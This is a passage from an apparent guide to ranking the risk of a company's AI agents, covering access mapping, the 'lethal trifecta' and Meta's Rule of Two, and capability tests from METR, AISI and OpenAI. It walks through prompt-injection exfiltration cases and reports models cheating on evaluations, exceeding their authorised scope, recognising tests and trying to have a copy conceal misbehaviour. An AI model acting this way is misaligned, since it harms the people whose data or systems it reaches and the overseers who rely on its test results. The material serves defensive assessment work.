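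The CV screener could leak data in this way even without network access of its own. If the recruiter's browser loads images in the shortlist, a hidden instruction in one CV could make the screener send out another applicant's details. The assessor has to check both what an agent can connect to and where its output appears.

It also matters whether an agent can choose where it sends information. An agent that can write only to a fixed list of colleagues is much less useful to an attacker than one that can write to any address. The same applies to web requests. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a travel assistant that may visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it has composed itself. An address the agent composes could contain the user's private information.

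Open internet access lets an agent receive content and send messages, and it usually also lets the agent act on other people's systems by filling in forms, opening accounts or attacking a server. "Can use the web" is therefore too vague for an inventory, because it could mean reading pages from a stored copy, sending requests to three named services or connecting to any machine on the internet.

### Why combinations matter

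A reviewer who checks an agent's tools one at a time can approve each of them and still end up with an agent that is easy to steal data from. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

A connector for GitHub provided all three in a single tool. An attacker could post a comment in a public project, where an agent would read it. The comment could contain instructions to copy information from a private project into a proposed code change that the attacker could see. Reading comments, opening private projects and proposing changes are normal parts of a programmer's work. The theft requires all of them, so removing any one would stop it.

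Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this type, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that carried the data out. But a supplier can fix only its own product. A company that connects an email tool from one supplier to a database tool from another can create the combination, possibly without either supplier knowing.

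These cases are mostly demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attack works but not how often criminals use it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection tops OWASP's 2026 list because practitioners ranked it first, and it would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible but hard to check, because failed attacks leave little public evidence. The case for looking at combinations depends less on how often these attacks happen than on how little effort they take, since an attacker may only need to send an email.

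Filtering does not reliably remove untrusted content from the combination, so an assessor should record an inbox as untrusted even if its messages are filtered. Willison argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets through an attacker who keeps trying. In a later post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), he describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper whose 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

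Several agents can also form the combination together. One might read email from strangers and write summaries, while another reads the summaries, has access to customer records and can send messages. The second agent never reads the emails themselves, but a summary could still include an instruction from one of them. The assessor therefore has to apply the test to connected agents as a group as well as to each agent alone.

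### Meta's Rule of Two and its critics

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. As Willison acknowledges, prompt injection can cause other and sometimes worse damage, such as deleting files or paying the wrong person. Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on his idea and covers these harms as well. The rule is that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
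- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should not act autonomously if a task needs all three in the same session. At a minimum, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta expects this limit to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

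Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. The company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run the assistant in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. Or it could require a person to check each new message unless the recipient is trusted, which restricts C. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate, and then open internal files. It has to lose that ability before opening the files because the web pages may have added an attacker's instructions to the session.

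Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram marking every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that do not matter to its user's security. He gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

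Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection if the sandbox really is closed, but it makes the assessor decide what counts as a sensitive system, which is difficult. The test coder might hold no private data and have no access to the company's live systems, which would suggest that it lacks B. Yet it can use the internet to reach systems that matter a great deal to other people. An assessor who considers only what is sensitive to the company could rank it too low.

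The limit to one session causes a second difficulty when an agent has lasting memory. The agent can read an attacker's text on Monday and open customer records on Tuesday. If the assessor ignored the memory, neither session would have all three properties, so text that the agent saved from an untrusted source should still count as untrusted in later sessions.

Meta says that an agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes, have excessive privileges or cause harm because a user confirmed a warning without reading it. It also says that some useful agents are hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive. The rule also doesn't measure how much an agent can do, so an agent that can spend €5 and one that can empty a bank account may have the same three properties. The rule works best for finding agents that need a closer look, but a score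 has to reflect how much damage each one could do.

### What the four agents can reach

The table applies these distinctions to the example company. "Way out" means a route by which an attacker could receive data.

| Agent | Payments | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | None | Reads applications, cannot change them | CVs | None, if the shortlist does not load images or links | No |
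| Marketing assistant | Buys advertisements with a company card, without approval | Reads customer records | Email and web pages | Email, web requests and advertisements | Yes |
| Invoice payer | Starts and approves payments up to €500, cannot add payees | Reads invoices and supplier details | Invoices from suppliers | None to outsiders | No |
| Test coder | None known | Unknown until someone searches the test environment | Anything on the internet | Any internet connection | Yes, if the environment holds private data or credentials |

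The marketing assistant has the complete combination, although the EU AI Act's list of uses ranked it about level with the invoice payer.

The invoice payer handles money but does not have the lethal trifecta. A false instruction hidden in an invoice could reach it, and it holds private supplier data, but it has no way to send that data to a stranger. The assessor should still check who writes the payment reference, a short text that the recipient of a bank payment can usually read. If the agent writes it, a dishonest supplier might obtain a little information. The company can prevent this by having the payment system fill in the invoice number.

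Under the Rule of Two, however, the invoice payer should not run without supervision if it reads invoices straight from suppliers, because it then has all three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to a sensitive system and changes that system's state by paying. A supplier could, for example, hide an instruction in an invoice to pay the same bill twice. The company could remove the first property by passing on only invoices that another system has matched to a genuine order, or it could require approval for payments. The two tests give different results because they cover different harms, and the invoice payer is far more likely to misspend money than to leak data.

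The CV screener has neither combination because it cannot change anything or send data out, but its shortlists could still be unfair.

The test coder's entry is incomplete until someone searches its environment for customer data, forgotten credentials and links to other systems. Even if the search finds nothing, the agent could still act on any outside system that accepts its connection. How much harm it could do there depends on what its model can do, which can't be determined from a list of connections.

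## Testing what an agent can do with its access

Replacing the model inside the test coder doesn't change the map of its connections, but it may change the risk. OpenAI tested two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on turning recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports scores of 5.5% for Sol and 39.0% for Astra. If the test coder were switched from Sol to Astra, it could reach the same machines, but the model behind it would be much more capable of breaking into them. Ordinary customers get a version of Astra that refuses the most advanced work of this kind, so the practical change would depend on how reliably it refuses.

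A new model can also reduce a risk. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra was far less likely than Sol to go beyond its authorised target. An access map cannot show either change, so a company has to test the agent as well.

### Testing the whole agent

The company should test the model, harness and tools together, in the versions and settings it uses, because an agent's performance depends on all three. A developer's published score applies to the developer's set-up, which may differ from the company's.

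The tasks should include the problems that come up in real work. Chen and colleagues point out that in live software, windows change while the agent is working and permission prompts appear after it has made a plan. For the invoice payer, a realistic set of tasks would include duplicate invoices, poor scans and part-deliveries, in roughly the proportions that the accounts department sees. The assessor can run the tasks on a copy of the payment system that moves no money.

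Four measurements matter for the rank, and a single overall score would hide the differences between them.

| Measurement | Question | Example for the invoice payer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the agent do the task at all, given several attempts? | Can it match a part-delivery to the right order? |
| Reliability | How often does it succeed on a single attempt? | How many invoices in a thousand does it pay wrongly? |
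| Resistance to prompt injection | How often does planted text change what it does? | Does a hidden line in an invoice make it pay twice? |
| Staying within scope | Does it keep to what its owner authorised when nobody is attacking it? | Does it split a €900 bill to get under its €500 limit? |

An agent may be able to do a task but not succeed every time. In SRE-Bench, one of the tests in OpenAI's announcement, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for an agent that gets one try at each payment. The company should look at the best result over many attempts when judging whether the test coder could break into a server, because one success is enough and a failed attempt may have no consequences for the agent.

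### How many runs are enough

Suppose the invoice payer handles 20 test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *f*)²⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An agent that succeeds in all 20 test runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, it would get about 140 wrong if it paid 1,000 invoices a month. A single failure in the 20 runs would raise the upper limit to about 22%.

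| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answers, except when the number is small.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases represent the real work, and repeating a few cases many times does not make them representative. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Similarly, running five invoices 60 times each would mostly measure how the agent handles those five. Three hundred different invoices would be a much better test, with a few repeated to see how much the results vary.

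Some tasks take hours and cost too much to run 300 times. For these tasks, the assessor should record the upper limit on the failure rate next to the result, because "no failures" after ten runs looks much more reassuring than it is.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of an agent's competence is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. A simple version of the curve is:

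*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* equals 0.8, or *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 11 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.75 hours and a 99% horizon of less than seven minutes. METR estimates *b* from its data, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The reliability required depends on the task, since a 50% success rate would be too low for paying invoices but more than enough for breaking into a server.

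METR (2026) got three very different readings for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

| How METR treats a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
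| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. For a company ranking agents, the cheating may be the more useful finding, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test may also break the rules of its job. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason for the company to test agents with its own prompts and tasks.

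Even a clean time horizon is easy to misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

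Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier.

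Agents also do worse on real work than the benchmarks suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites OpenAI's November figures, in which its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

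In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of those lengths are 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, but other evidence points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

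A published horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular company's work. But an agent with a low success rate can still be dangerous. One that succeeded in a quarter of its attempted break-ins would be a serious threat, even though the same success rate would make it too unreliable for ordinary work.

### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for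 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with one between 26% and 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the difference on "The Last Ones" could be chance, although the success on "Cooling Tower" suggests real improvement. Either way, an inventory should record the exact version of each model, because an update can matter even if the product's name stays the same.

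The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The result is still relevant to the test coder, because an open internet connection can reach weakly defended networks too.

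### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on the same set of games with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

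The difference in reasoning effort between the two best scores does not explain the gap between them. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the other harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

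OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize measured both of Astra's results itself and considers both useful. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Mixing scores from the two leads to large errors. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

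A company that tested an agent with a basic harness could therefore rank it far too low. If a programmer later turned on better memory, the agent might become much more capable with no change to its model or permissions. The company should test the agent again after such a change, just as it would after switching to a new model.

### Measuring resistance to prompt injection

A test of prompt injection should cover every way outsiders can get text to the agent. For the marketing assistant, the assessor would plant instructions in emails, attachments, web pages and the parts of customer records that customers write. The assessor should score what the agent does, such as whether it sends a dummy customer record outside the company, because an agent can write that it has ignored an instruction and still carry it out. Running the same tasks without the planted text shows which errors the agent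 would have made anyway.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the success rate of each one. If a planted email works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should report the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a realistic number of attempts.

A fixed list of attacks also makes an agent look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt when something fails, as the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. An assessor who has time for only a fixed list can use it to compare two versions of an agent, but a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

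Checks outside the model can also change the result. On OpenAI's broader benchmark of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the older model, Sol, had a failure rate of 22.0% without extra protection, and the newer one, Astra, had a rate of 2.4%. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that can reject an action, the rates fell to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, so customers should check whether the reviewer works as well on their own tasks.

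### Staying within authorised scope

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents compromised another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gave models very difficult or impossible cyber tasks and checked whether they would target the surrounding systems instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol did so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. The launch announcement gives 48% for Sol and also zero for Astra. The difference between the models is large in both sources, but Astra's zero is weaker evidence if it comes from only a few runs.

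A good test result may not carry over to the next version of a model. Later in September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An organisation that had tested an agent running on GPT-6 Astra would have had no grounds to assume that the agent would behave as well on GPT-6.1 Astra.

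A company can build a milder version of this test from its own work. It could give the test coder a task it cannot complete with its tools, and place a dummy credential where the agent is likely to find it. A well-behaved agent would report that it is stuck. The assessor should repeat the test with different tasks and wordings, in an environment that someone has checked is isolated.

### Tests that understate ability

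Some tests limit an agent more than its deployment will, so a company should not judge an agent that can work all night by a ten-minute test. AISI caps most of its shorter cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and expects that models would do even better with more.

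Refusals can also hide what an agent is able to do. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Some requests still got through, so an agent that declines to attack a server in a test may still be able to do it. Most customers cannot turn the restrictions off, so they must rely on the developer or an institute such as AISI to estimate what the underlying model can do.

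Agents' abilities also grow fast enough to make old test results misleading. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The exact pace is uncertain because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. Even so, annual testing would be too infrequent for an agent whose model changes several times a year.

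### Models that recognise tests

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

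This makes Astra's clean scope results harder to interpret. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training worked, but the model may instead have recognised the tests. When OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. METR argues that an ordinary test before release cannot rule out evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

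A customer does not have that access, but it can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise. The assessor could mix test invoices into an ordinary day's batch, with realistic supplier names and amounts, and block the payments at a later step. Comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from live work may also reveal a difference. Even so, the company should still count broad access in the agent's rank when the agent passes a scope test.

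### Developers' capability thresholds

Some developers rank their own models by the severe harm those models could make possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

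In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including Sol, no higher than High.

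On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, and Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones, on which the models got the 39.0% and 5.5% scores described earlier. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

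The designation means that the model could do great damage in the wrong setting, but it is only one input to an agent's rank. OpenAI says Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access", which vary from one agent to another. If the company ran all four agents on Astra, they would share the Critical level, but the CV screener would still have no network connection, while the test coder could reach the whole internet.

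The level also covers only severe harm, so it doesn't help estimate how often the invoice payer will misread an amount or whether the marketing assistant will obey a stranger's email. A higher level does not mean that a model is more likely to misbehave. OpenAI's thresholds place Astra above Sol, but it was Sol that went beyond its authorised target in about half of the scope tests.

The safeguards that come with a high level can interrupt an agent's work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface will stop. If the invoice payer used that interface, the company would need to test what happens when it stops halfway through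 a batch, and whether restarting it pays any supplier twice.

### What to test in the four agents

The company cannot run every test on every agent, so it should begin with the ones that could change a rank.

| Agent | Most useful test | Result that should raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break or a hidden instruction | The shortlist changes |
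| Marketing assistant | Planted instructions in email, web pages and customer records, with many attempts and changing wording | A dummy customer record leaves the company, or the agent makes a purchase nobody requested |
| Invoice payer | At least 300 varied invoices, including duplicates and bills just over the limit | It pays a bill twice or splits one to avoid approval |
| Test coder | Impossible tasks with decoy credentials, in a properly closed copy of its environment | It uses a decoy or tries to reach a system outside its task |

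The test coder needs to be tested in the closed copy because testing it in its current environment could harm other people's systems. Until that copy exists, the company can rely on published evaluations to judge the model's cyber abilities, and should assume the agent can use those abilities on anything it can reach.

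## Turning access and capability into a score

The example company now has a map of what each agent can reach and a plan for testing what each can do, but it still needs a way to decide which agent to examine first. That means comparing the danger of access to a customer database with the danger of access to a payment system, and deciding how much a missing approval step adds to either. Published scoring methods make these judgments differently, so an agent can rank near the top under one and in the middle under another.

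### Multiplying four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst outcome that could follow if an AI system made a mistake or someone misused it. The assessor rates four factors and multiplies the ratings:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
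| Criticality | The organisation uses the system for convenience | Revenue, safety, security or legal compliance depends on the system |
| Autonomy | The system makes recommendations that a person reviews | It chains tools, launches jobs or adapts from one session to the next |
| Permission | It has narrow, read-only access to data that is not sensitive | It can change live systems or move data between security zones |
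| Impact | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain any single failure | Damage spreads widely and is hard to reverse |

"Permission" here includes access as well as what the agent may do with it.

The white paper's text mentions a five-point scale, but its scoring table has only three ratings: 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. In one example, an agent that can change who has access to live systems is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. These ratings multiply to 54, but the printed score is 48, which no four ratings from 1 to 3 can produce. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of the method, gives the same figure.

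The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a third-party web page, describes CBRA differently from the original. It uses ratings from 1 to 4 and numerical bands of 1 to 6 for low, 7 to 24 for medium, and 25 or more for high. The original has no fourth rating, and it describes its low, medium and high tiers by the harm a failure could do, without linking them to scores.

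On the original three-point scale, the company might score its agents like this:

| Agent | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Marketing assistant | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Invoice payer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Test coder, if its label were true | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Test coder, with its open connection | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

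The CV screener and the invoice payer rate high on criticality because hiring carries legal duties and the company has to pay its suppliers. It could manage without the other two agents. The spending limit and the fixed list of suppliers keep down the invoice payer's scores for permission and impact. The test coder moves from last place to joint first once the assessor counts its internet connection.

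A four-point scale would give about 48 for the marketing assistant and the test coder, 24 for the invoice payer and 12 for the CV screener. The order is the same, and the third-party bands would make the first two high and the others medium. But Gamut's similar published scheme, which has a top score of 81, starts its high band at 37, so an agent scoring 27 would only be medium. A company that wants numerical bands has to choose its own.

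The Cloud Security Alliance advises assessors to keep the four ratings and the reasons for them, because systems with the same total can carry very different risks. The marketing assistant and the test coder have the same four ratings, so the reasons are needed to show that one could leak customer records and the other could attack a stranger's server.

The score can also conflict with the white paper's own tiers. The paper gives a medical system that recommends drug doses as an example of high risk. That system might rate 3 each for criticality and impact, 2 for permission because it reads patient records, and 1 for autonomy because a doctor reviews its advice. Its score would be 18, the same as the invoice payer's and lower than the marketing assistant's. The paper is also unclear about hiring. It gives CV screening as an example of medium risk but later includes employment decisions among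 the uses it would flag as high risk.

### Letting the highest rating decide

Liu and colleagues designed their TrustX framework so that many low ratings would not hide a serious danger. The assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high tier. Full autonomy, where the user can only observe, also puts it in the high tier.

The table gives the condition for a 3 on each dimension and one reasonable set of ratings for the four agents, assuming each agent remembers only the current session. Nobody has searched the test coder's environment for sensitive data, so its rating for sensitive data follows OWASP's general advice to use the worst case when several impacts are possible.

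| Dimension | Condition for a 3 | CV screener | Marketing assistant | Invoice payer | Test coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
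| Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Control authority | Control over fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions or inferring new facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
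| Data egress paths | Several tools or outside routes for data to leave | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **1.58** | **2.50** | **1.75** | **2.25** |

All four agents are in the high tier, so the tier does not help the company choose between them. The CV screener qualifies on one rating, because job applications contain legally protected personal data. The marketing assistant has seven ratings of 3. Correcting the test coder's label does not change its tier, because its autonomy alone is enough to put it in the high tier.

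The averages would separate the agents, but the framework means them only to distinguish low risk from medium, and as written they cannot. An agent is low risk if every dimension is rated 1 and the average is below 1.5, but twelve 1s always average 1. An agent is medium risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, but an average that high requires at least one rating above 1, which already rules out low risk. The company could still use the averages to order agents within a tier, as long as it also looked at the individual ratings.

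Few agents can be low risk under this rule, because memory that lasts for a session scores a 2 for persistence and most agents need to remember what they have just done. Liu and colleagues score seven illustrative agents and rate four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. One of the medium-risk agents is a code-completion tool whose suggestions have no effect until a developer accepts them.

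Another example from Liu and colleagues shows how much a score depends on the assessor. They describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for action authority, the rating for read-only or advisory systems. A 3 seems to fit better and would move the agents from medium to high. With a 1, they rank below a decision support system that only gives advice but handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and say they wrote detailed rubrics to reduce this.

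They also expect critics to call the rule too restrictive, and mention software that transcribes medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service as a useful product with high-risk features. They answer that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good reason to flag every 3, but it doesn't help an organisation decide which agents its few reviewers should check when most have a 3.

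For a group of agents, the framework assigns the highest tier of any member. This accounts for a risky agent passing bad output to a safer one, but it misses danger that comes only from the combination. In the earlier example of one agent that summarises strangers' email for another, both could be rated medium if the second held only confidential records and sent messages through a few controlled channels. The group would then be rated medium too, although together the agents have the lethal trifecta. *Risk assessment*, documentation from the security company Lakera, includes a rule that conditions rated low or medium individually can combine into a critical finding.

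### Rating each risk separately

The Singapore framework produces a list of risks that need controls, rather than one score for each agent. An assessor starts with the agent's capabilities, which the framework defines broadly and sorts into three groups: cognitive, such as planning; interaction, such as browsing or making payments; and operational, such as running code. A register then links each capability to the risks it brings. Other risks come from the model, tools, instructions and memory, or from the system's design.

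Each entry also needs a way for the system to fail and a harm that could result. For example, an agent with internet access (the capability) could be manipulated by a malicious website (the failure) and leak data (the harm). Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or real cases support.

The assessor rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact depends on the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system, so this method takes deployment context into account. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and only risks that meet both minimums require controls.

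Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two invented agents. Researcher searches the web and writes reports, and Vibe Coder builds and deploys simple web applications.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that remain | 10 | 25 |

The company in the Vibe Coder example chose a lower minimum for likelihood, which would leave more risks on the list even for the same agent. A count also gives a minor nuisance the same weight as a disaster. For both reasons, the counts don't show that Vibe Coder is two and a half times as risky.

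The examples do not match the published register either. The register has 46 risks, but 48 supposedly apply to Vibe Coder. Researcher's remaining ten risks include numbers 53 and 54, as well as number 9, which is rated only 2 and 1 in the appendix and listed there as not relevant. The numbers may come from an earlier version of the register. An organisation can use the method, but it should not treat these counts as benchmarks.

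GovTech's *For AI Developers*, an online guide to the framework, changes the rule. It multiplies impact by likelihood and keeps risks that score above 9. In its example, a fact-checking system, 6 of 35 risks remain, and two separate minimums of 3 would have kept the same six. For the example company's agents, the choice of rule matters more:

| Agent | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Both at least 3? | Product above 9? |
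|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | It unfairly excludes applicants | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes (12) |
| Marketing assistant | A planted instruction makes it leak customer records | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes (20) |
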